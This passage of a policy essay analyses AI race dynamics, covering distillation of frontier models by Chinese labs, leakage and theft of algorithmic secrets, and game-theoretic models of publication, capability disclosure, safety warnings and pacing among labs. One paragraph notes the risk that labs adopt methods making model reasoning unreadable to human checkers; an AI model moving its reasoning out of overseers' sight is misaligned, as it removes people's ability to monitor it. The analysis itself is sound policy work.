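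Toner's testimony predates Anthropic's report of the much larger campaigns of the summer, so distillation may matter more now. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. If that is true, distillation can pass on some of a new model's abilities within weeks. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it does not say how large the gains were. Anthropic also has an interest in how much distillation is thought to matter, because it supports export controls and argues that China's progress is no evidence against them.

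China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment.

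Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had made a similar defence after the June accusation. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Such replies mostly concern whether distillation is legitimate and offer little evidence about how much it helped.

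### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Many of a lab's most valuable secrets are short enough for an employee to remember. Toner says they are often a few sentences long and frequently move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs. Withholding papers does not prevent this.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting such "algorithmic insights" and identified 44 ways the insights could leak. They argue that insights are harder to protect than model weights. A lab can keep weights, which are large files, on a few guarded servers, but an insight may exist at the same time in code, design documents, messages and the memories of everyone who has worked with it.

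An insight, however important, is harder to protect when it is short, when many employees need it, and when outsiders can infer it from the product. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could leak it in a conversation at a party. A complete training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to leak by accident.

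Buck, an AI safety researcher with many contacts at the labs, guesses that working at one would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This suggests that well-connected outsiders soon hear much of what insiders know. But his estimate concerns information useful for making AI safe, so it may not apply to training methods.

A researcher in San Francisco is more likely than one in Beijing to have a friend at OpenAI, and Epoch suspects that the leading labs in the Bay Area benefit most from being near one another. Researchers also move both from leading labs to followers and from followers to leading labs, and the richest labs can usually pay more for the people they want. Conversations and job changes may therefore help the leaders keep up with each other more than they help Chinese labs keep up with the leaders. If so, published papers matter more to distant followers because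 they have fewer other ways to learn about new methods.

Theft is another way to get unpublished work. Toner cites three cases:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.
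- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

Withholding papers would have prevented none of these, and it may make theft more attractive by leaving rivals fewer legal ways to learn the same things. Preventing theft requires security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of it, based mainly on dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The lower two are mostly ordinary good practice. The upper two, meant to stop the most capable attackers, could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A thief also needs enough compute, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe, so a large competitor gains far more from a theft than a small one does.

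### How fast secrets leaked in older industries

Technology leaks in other industries too. The economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 paper *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Manufacturing processes tended to leak more slowly than products. Rivals' sources included departing employees, suppliers, customers, patents, conversations between engineers, and taking products apart.

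A year is a long time in AI, so Mansfield's findings don't show that secrecy is futile there, though they are often read that way. A training method kept secret for a year would stay exclusive for longer than the five to eight months by which the best Chinese models lag. Reasoning models spread in much less than a year, but they were a visible change in the product. Most training methods are more like Mansfield's manufacturing processes, because customers see the result but not how the company produced it.

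### How much a paper adds

How much a lab gives away by publishing depends on when its rivals would otherwise have learned the same thing. If a rival would learn a method X months after the leader through its fastest other channel, and the leader publishes after Y months, publication gives the rival the method X − Y months early, or gives it nothing if Y is at least X.

Suppose a method increases effective compute 1.5 times and would otherwise stay secret for a year. If the leader publishes it after three months, a rival that adopts it immediately will be up to 1.8 months closer for the next nine months. If the rival would have worked it out within two months of the leader, as can easily happen between OpenAI and Anthropic, publishing it then doesn't reduce the leader's advantage.

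Publishing a year of new methods all at once, however, would be a serious loss for a lab that leads its Chinese competitors by five to eight months. Those methods multiply effective compute about threefold, which is worth almost five months of progress. The ratio of shared progress to compute growth that Mertens and colleagues found would lower this estimate to a little over two months, but they probably overstate the growth of compute. Both estimates assume that the competitors had not already learned any of the methods and had enough compute and skilled staff to use them.

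The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a large body of detailed training methods that can't be inferred from the product, but weak for a single method that rivals are about to discover or for the general idea behind a product already on sale. If a lab withholds its papers but sells its best model to the public, followers can still distill that model, which by Epoch's estimate may help them as much as a year of new methods.

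## What happens when a leader shares its methods

Publishing a method can bring rivals a few months closer and also change how fast labs want to go and how many stay in the race. Bostrom examined these wider effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most leading developers still published much of their work. He uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

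Bostrom thinks the immediate effect of sharing methods is small but good, because more people can use techniques that already exist. The effect on later research depends on whether the lab chooses to share. If one lab shares by choice, its rivals have about as much reason to invest as before, and progress probably speeds up. If a law or custom makes every lab share, each lab earns less from its own discoveries and may do less research. Bostrom could not say whether such a rule would speed up or slow AI progress.

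In the long run, Bostrom worries less about the speed of the race than about how close it becomes. Labs with the same algorithms differ only in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front at the end. Like Aschenbrenner, Bostrom thinks a lab needs a long lead to stop and make its AI safe without a less careful competitor passing it. A lab also needs that lead to use a safety measure that makes its AI slower or less capable.

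Openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. But openness need not spread control evenly. If compute is scarce, power will go to whoever can afford the most chips. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win. Bostrom also thinks that rules might be harder to agree on in a world with many powerful developers, and tentatively concludes that full openness late in the race would increase the risk of a global catastrophe.

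A lab could avoid some of this by publishing early and stopping later, as Sutskever proposed in his 2016 email. Early methods would have spread by the end of the race anyway, so publishing them gives away little advantage. But if the lab is free to change its mind, nobody can take early openness as a promise to share the final result. Bostrom makes an exception for safety techniques, which he thinks labs should share throughout if they can do so without revealing much else. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety work, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

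### Why competing labs go faster than suits them

Bostrom assumes that labs will keep racing after they see each other's methods. Gan's model gives a reason to doubt this, at least if every lab publishes everything.

The labs in the model are going through a takeoff that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A lab that does more capability research reaches the end of the takeoff earlier and has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain.

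Slowing down has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety research continues in the meantime, so a lab knows more by the time it builds its most dangerous models. But it also spends longer running models that are already somewhat dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe is

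P = 1 − e^(−H)

A V of 1 percent means that waiting another month lowers H by 0.01. At the pace the racing labs choose, the extra safety knowledge adds 10.8 percentage points to V and the longer exposure subtracts 2.6, so V is a little over 8 percent. V falls as the labs slow down.

Whether a lab is willing to wait depends on four other quantities:

- N is the number of labs, which is three in the main scenario.
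- r is the discount rate, or how much less a lab values its future gains for each month it has to wait. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, again 0.075 per month.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain. Gan sets it at one half.

Suppose three labs are level and one considers taking an extra month. Its own models cause only a third of the danger, so waiting alone removes V/3. The lab loses 0.25 percent to discounting. It also becomes less likely to win. Under the contest formula its chance falls from 33.3 percent by about 1.7 percentage points, which is a twentieth of its chance. Since half of what it expects to gain comes from the prize, this costs it 2.5 percent of the total. In symbols, the lab stops slowing down when

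V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

and multiplying by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger by at least that much.

Now suppose a common rule makes all the labs wait together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and the labs get the full safety benefit of the delay instead of a third of it. The only cost left is discounting, so the coordinated condition is

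V = r

or 0.25 percent a month. Labs under a common rule would therefore accept a month of delay for a thirty-third of the safety benefit that a racing lab demands. The difference in outcomes is just as extreme:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three separate labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
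| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the 50 percent is the assumed pace of research to which Gan fitted κ. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a racing lab demands only 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed pace. The equations explain why competing labs might go faster than they would together, but they don't measure how much faster real labs are going.

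### If every lab published everything at once

If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. That frontier's speed depends on the labs' average research share, and in the model they all reach the end of the takeoff on the same day.

A lab can no longer get ahead by doing more research or fall behind by doing less. Its chance of winning the prize is 1/N either way, so the term κ(N−1)π disappears. The other term shrinks from Nr to r. With separate frontiers, a lab that waited a month alone lost r and removed only its own share of the danger. With a shared frontier, a lab that cuts its research enough to delay the frontier by a month still loses r, but it delays every lab and reduces the danger from all of them, so it gains all of V. Each lab therefore slows down until V = r, as it would under a common rule, even though no rule requires it.

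In Gan's model, sharing methods makes labs safer by weakening their incentive to invest, since private research no longer gives a lab an advantage. Bostrom treats this weaker incentive as a possible drawback of making every lab open.

Real publication would fall short of this ideal. If each lab published its findings three months late, it would have a three-month head start on everything it discovered. At κ = 0.075, this head start would multiply its odds against any one rival by about 1.25, which gives it some reason to race again. Labs could also keep part of their research private and compete on that. The model leaves out foreign labs, which could read everything and publish nothing, and would catch up while the domestic labs slowed down.

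The assumption that all the labs arrive on the same day is also doubtful. As Bostrom points out, labs with the same methods can still have different amounts of compute. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, so a lab might respond to full publication by competing for chips instead of ideas. It would also still want better models to sell. Gan's analysis leaves out this incentive by assuming that labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff.

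The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) is the real proposal closest to Gan's ideal. Its preferred option is total research transparency, in which outsiders could see everything the researchers see except model weights and some training data.

The plan uses the way models reason to illustrate the change in incentives. Today's models reason largely in readable text, which helps people check what the models are doing. But each company has a reason to look for more powerful methods that would make the reasoning unreadable, because a rival might find them first. If rivals could immediately see and copy such a method, a company that adopted it would give up safety without gaining a lasting lead.

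Secret projects could also use the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if methods were published, compared with 47 percent if researchers worked inside a secure site and released only redacted reports, and 14 percent if the researchers also could not leave. It still prefers publication because it considers badly designed regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. Besides incentives, its plan includes an agreement between the United States and China that would directly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms.

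### How sharing can keep more labs in the race

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* (2026) proposes requiring any lab that uses a new model internally to let researchers at other labs use it too. The essay argues that this would make automating AI research less attractive, because rivals would also benefit. But it concedes that sharing would probably speed up progress in the short term by letting lagging firms back into the race, and that a slowdown is easier to arrange among fewer firms.

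Gan's results show why the number of labs matters when they keep their findings private. The second column below is the right-hand side of the racing condition, which is the safety benefit a lab requires before it will wait another month.

| Labs | Benefit demanded, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
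| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With more labs, each one is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. The last two rows have the same outcome because a lab that spends 5 percent of its compute on safety can't spend more than 95 percent on research.

This table assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they stand to gain. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

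*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

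The critical number of firms matters for publication too. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make them safer because they can spend more on both speed and safety. Publishing a method that makes training cheaper is a bit like giving every firm more resources. If the comparison holds, the same paper could reduce risk when there are two labs but increase it when there are six.

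The objection that sharing keeps more labs in the race applies mainly to partial sharing. In Gan's model, when every lab publishes everything at once, the condition is V = r for any number of labs, so an extra lab does no harm. But a lab that publishes selected methods several months late may help a struggling competitor survive without giving anyone a reason to slow down. In the model, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. Partial sharing can therefore be worse than either full publication or secrecy.

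### When one lab publishes alone

A lab can't bring about Gan's ideal case by itself. If only one lab publishes, its discoveries no longer put it ahead, so it has less reason to hurry. But its rivals can still get ahead with theirs.

Gan calculates what happens if one of three labs slows down alone to the pace of the common rule. The other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three slowed down, it would fall to 6 percent. Gan doesn't model a lab that publishes alone, but a lab that slowed down and also published would probably reduce the risk less than one that only slowed down, because its rivals could use its findings to go faster.

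A lab can still benefit from publishing its research even if its rivals don't publish theirs. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a game in which each team wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best rival, or as little as possible behind. A team that opens its work benefits from the outside community, for example through bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts researchers, but its rivals benefit too. The team should publish if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

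When a leader publishes its methods, a distant rival may learn more than a close one. Suppose the leader has 100 points of progress, a close rival has 95 and a distant rival has 80. Publishing everything would add 2 points to the leader, 20 to the distant rival and none to the close rival, which already knows the methods.

| What the leader publishes | Leader | Close rival | Distant rival | Leader's margin |
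|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 95 | 80 | 5 |
| Three quarters | 101.5 | 95 | 95 | 6.5 |
| Everything | 102 | 95 | 100 | 2 |

The leader does best by publishing until the distant rival catches up with the close one. Helping the distant rival any further would make it the leader's main competitor. This fits the case where the leading labs know each other's methods and other developers don't. A leader can then publish some of its work without hurting its position, as long as those other developers stay far behind.

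Teams that are far behind have more reason to publish, because they still gain from outside help and the leaders probably learn little from them. Mladenovic and colleagues show that such a team may want to open its work even if everyone else keeps theirs closed. This is consistent with many Chinese developers releasing their weights while the American leaders mostly don't, though the Chinese developers may have other reasons, such as finding customers abroad.

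The game leaves out catastrophes and assumes that every team knows exactly what it and its rivals would gain. Mladenovic and colleagues describe the game as winner-takes-all, but the teams in it care about the size of their margin. If only first place counted, the leader in the example above could publish everything and still win.

### Sharing with a rival that agrees to stop

A leader could also offer its methods to a rival in return for the rival leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines such a bargain between two states.

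In the model, two states each decide in every period whether to fund research. Research may produce an ordinary advance, which is useful immediately, or an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more advance will produce transformative AI. The state that develops it first receives a large benefit from then on, and the other suffers a continuing loss.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts doing research, the bargain ends and they race. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both avoid the accidents that the follower's research would have caused.

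Whether the two sides accept the deal depends on the size of the gap. If ordinary advances aren't worth much, a follower that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If ordinary advances are valuable enough to keep the follower going however far behind it is, the deal may work only at intermediate gaps. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the follower would rather try to win. At three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to give anything away.

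Such an intermediate gap exists only if discoveries are frequent and ordinary advances are not so valuable that the leader would rather keep them to itself. Each discovery must also be unlikely to be the decisive one, so that both sides expect the deal to last. The stakes must be high as well. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race less damaging, the follower became willing to accept a deal at any gap, but the leader no longer feared defeat enough to offer one.

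Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. A follower that receives only money learns nothing, so it falls further behind until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal from the start. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to the leader that it can still threaten to resume racing.

The bargain can sometimes survive without inspections. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents would do serious harm, the follower gains too little from secret research to risk losing the deal. If the follower can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over, and the follower can't tell whether the leader is cheating.

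Stafford and Trager cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical example. Under the treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Security guarantees from allies also helped keep that number low, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is therefore evidence that states will accept such a bargain, but weaker evidence that the bargain is why so few have nuclear weapons.

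AI companies would find a similar deal harder to make. The model has one follower, but a leading lab has several, and it would have to share its methods privately with those that agreed to stop their own research, because publishing them would also help the labs that refused. A follower that closed its research department might also be unable to restart quickly, which would weaken the threat that keeps the leader sharing. In the model, a follower can get a discovery only by making it or receiving it from the leader, but AI methods also leak. Followers might therefore already know most of the leader's older discoveries, and sharing newer ones would shrink the lead it was trying to protect.

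## What happens when a leader reveals how far it has got

Test scores, demonstrations and warnings can change rivals' plans even though they don't explain how to build the system. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this effect and were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when no team knows how well any team is doing, including its own.

### When teams know where they stand

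In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

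Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If both know these numbers, the leader has to drop almost all its precautions to stay ahead. With a safety level of 0.5 it would score 1.4, and the follower could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would prefer a nearly 40 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, the size of its lead, because the follower would then have to drop every precaution to win, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins, but with a 90 percent chance of disaster.

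If each team knows only its own capability, the same leader is far more careful. Its capability is 1.9 out of a possible 2, so it will probably win anyway. It therefore chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster.

Knowing a rival's capability helps when the teams are far apart. A leader with a capability of 1.6 that knows its rival has 0.4 can take every precaution and still win. If it doesn't know, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs an unnecessary 20 percent risk of disaster.

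Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

As µ rises, skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less, so the risk falls in every column. It falls more slowly when both teams' capabilities are public. A team that sees only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner takes big risks only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks if the two teams are close in capability, which happens more often.

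When enmity is lower, disaster can instead be less likely if the teams know each other's capabilities. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

The column in which no developer knows how far anyone has got, itself included, is the safest but the least relevant today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to that position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now test their own models and their rivals' public ones, so in practice they choose between the situations in the other two columns.

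### How much a small lead matters

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that state i beats state j is

p = e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]

where k is capability minus safety and m is decisiveness. Gan's formula has the same form, with arrival dates in place of performance. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 95 percent at m = 30.

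Making capabilities public leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut corners on safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on m. When m is very high, a state that is slightly more reckless than a close rival almost certainly wins, so both keep cutting safety until little remains. When m is lower, the same recklessness raises a state's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, and both soon become more careful.

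Secrecy makes states respond less to the decisiveness of the race (m). A state that can't see its rival's progress has to plan for all the opponents it might face, and few of those are close enough for a small sacrifice of safety to decide the race. So as decisiveness falls, public knowledge of each state's progress becomes safer than secrecy. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this switch happens at m = 6.

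Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the theory. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up. The Americans couldn't check, believed they were behind, and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival. It pushed President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent, and the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

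South Africa kept its progress secret. It assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, although it was on bad terms with both superpowers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't also test it. The missile case does suggest that secrecy leaves room for exaggeration. True information about Soviet missiles would have calmed the Americans. The truth about the German bomb project would also have calmed Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

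Decisiveness can also change during a race. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference an extra month of work would make. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their remaining time fairly accurately, and they put speed ahead of safety. If AI follows the same course, publishing capability results could be harmless early on but dangerous near the end.

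### When news of a lead deters a rival and when it spurs one

The states and teams in these models have fixed capabilities. They can skimp on safety, but they can't work harder or give up. In Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021), firms choose their effort. Two firms each need two breakthroughs, and the first to make both gets the patent. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, as a rocket company does with a test launch.

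How the rival reacts depends on its own progress. If firms know each other's position and don't discount the future, Kocourek's equations imply that a rival with no breakthrough would work 30 percent less once the other firm has one. A rival that has already made its first breakthrough would work 76 percent harder, because the two are now level and either could win with its next success.

A firm deciding whether to reveal a breakthrough doesn't know which of these rivals it faces. Kocourek finds that a firm reveals immediately only if research is so hard that the rival has probably made no breakthrough and won't for a long time. If research is easy, firms never reveal, since each expects the other to catch up soon. If the difficulty is in between, each would like the other to reveal first. Once one firm has revealed, the other never does, so the firm that revealed first ends up knowing less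 than its rival.

A milestone can also show that something is possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) traces research on disclosures that leak useful information to rivals back to a 1983 paper by Bhattacharya and Ritter, and describes two recent additions. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), a rival learns from a milestone both that the project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose the milestone when it would discourage the rival more than encourage it. OpenAI faced this problem when it released its first reasoning model, o1.

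Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found roughly this pattern among drug companies, using data on individual clinical trials. When a strong rival disclosed that it was starting an early trial, firms invested less in the same area of medicine, because a strong rival is hard to catch. They invested more when the rival was weak, because its trial suggested that the area was promising and still open.

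Leads among the top three American labs last only weeks, so an announcement by one of them is more likely to spur the other two than to deter them. A leader has a better chance of discouraging a small developer that is many months behind and short of compute. But close rivals see the same announcement, and the leader usually cares more about them.

### Warnings that double as progress reports

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may want to warn the people who can protect against it. Ding models this situation with that lab (A), a rival lab (B), and defenders who can, for example, patch vulnerable software. Lab A privately learns whether it has solid evidence of a danger, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. The warning proves the danger but gives no other details. Defenders then act on it, and B either keeps to its schedule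 or brings forward its next push for better models.

Advanced projects are more likely to make dangerous findings, so B takes a warning from A as a clue that A is advanced. A confirmed danger makes rushing riskier, but A's progress makes catching up more valuable, as long as B can still contest the lead. If the lead were insurmountable, the news would discourage B, and A would have a reason to advertise it.

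In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 by accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. Either way, B loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 from added risk once it knows the danger is real. B therefore accelerates only if it is at least 60 percent sure that A is advanced. Among labs with evidence of danger, 70 percent are advanced. If a law made all of these labs report their evidence, B would expect to gain 7 and lose 6 by accelerating, so it would accelerate after every report.

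Voluntary warnings are less informative, because an advanced lab loses 3 when B accelerates and a less advanced lab loses only 1. Suppose a lab gains 4 from giving a warning and loses anything from 0 to 12 preparing it.

- If B never accelerated, a third of both kinds of lab would warn. Then 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would want to accelerate.
- If B always accelerated, advanced labs would warn only when the cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Only 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and B would rather keep to its schedule.

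The outcome lies between these. Of the labs with evidence of danger, 18 percent of the advanced ones and 28 percent of the others issue a warning. Exactly 60 percent of warnings therefore come from advanced labs. At that share, B is equally well off whether or not it accelerates, and it accelerates after 61 percent of warnings.

A government that wanted more warnings could pay for them. In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and B's acceleration raises it by 4. The table shows the effect of different payments. The last column averages over all projects, including those with no danger to report.

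| Payment for a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | B accelerates after a warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small payment makes everyone safer because labs publish warnings they would otherwise have withheld, but a large one makes B race so often that the warnings do more harm than good. Someone who examined only the published warnings would miss this, because the share that comes from advanced labs stays between 60 and 61 percent throughout.

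When the lab isn't paid to warn, its voluntary warnings always lower the risk in Ding's model. Its only reward is then preventing an accident, and it has to pay for the warning and may lose ground to B. It therefore warns only if the warning prevents more danger than B's reaction creates. In the top row of the table, each warning lowers the risk by 3 percentage points through the defenders and raises it by less than half a point through B.

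This guarantee fails if the lab gains in some other way, for example through publicity. It can also fail if a warning protects the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people. Both are easy to imagine for a company that sells AI.

Ding also considers a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but that B can't see. If labs can use it alongside public warnings, and are paid 3.25 for using either, some advanced labs report privately. B then accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings, down from 61 percent, and more labs of both kinds report what they found. The fall in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. All these numbers are only illustrative, but a private channel helps in the model for a general reason: it lets the labs with the most to lose report without alerting a competitor.

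### Restraint without a finish line

Several of these models assume a prize that ends the race, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does not. In its model, two firms earn profits continuously, and each earns more when its own capability rises and less when its rival's does. Each firm can develop at full speed, pause, or choose any speed in between. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed that is slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

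Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of it. A firm's own development at full speed adds 60 percent a year to its profits, and its rival's takes away 40 percent. Profits then grow 20 percent a year if both firms race and 10 percent if both pace. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain pacing.
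- If it is above 30 percent, racing forever is no longer stable. A firm would give up half of its own 60 percent growth for a while to avoid the danger, even against a rival that never slowed down.
- Between 10 and 30 percent, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing if the risk is above 10 percent, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm keeps to the slower pace because its rival would notice cheating and start racing too. Knowing a rival's capability supports restraint here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it could destroy restraint. Teams in that older model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards.

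Firms can respond only to what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other reacts. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 30 percent a year, the formula gives these limits:

| Risk of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
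|---|---|
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months |
| 20% a year | almost 3 years |

Real delays are similar in length. At a risk of 12 percent, pacing would still work with a delay of six weeks, which is how long Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement. It would not work with a delay of seven months, the time between GPT-4's training and its release. Labs could shorten the delay by announcing what their internal models can do or by letting outside evaluators test them.

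If only the leader revealed its progress, it would get just part of the benefit. Its rivals would know it was keeping to a safe pace, but it would not know whether they were. Announcements also have to be believable, or they invite suspicion, as Khrushchev's boasts did.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. It begins with an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In the model, each firm would rather stop if the other did, but if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

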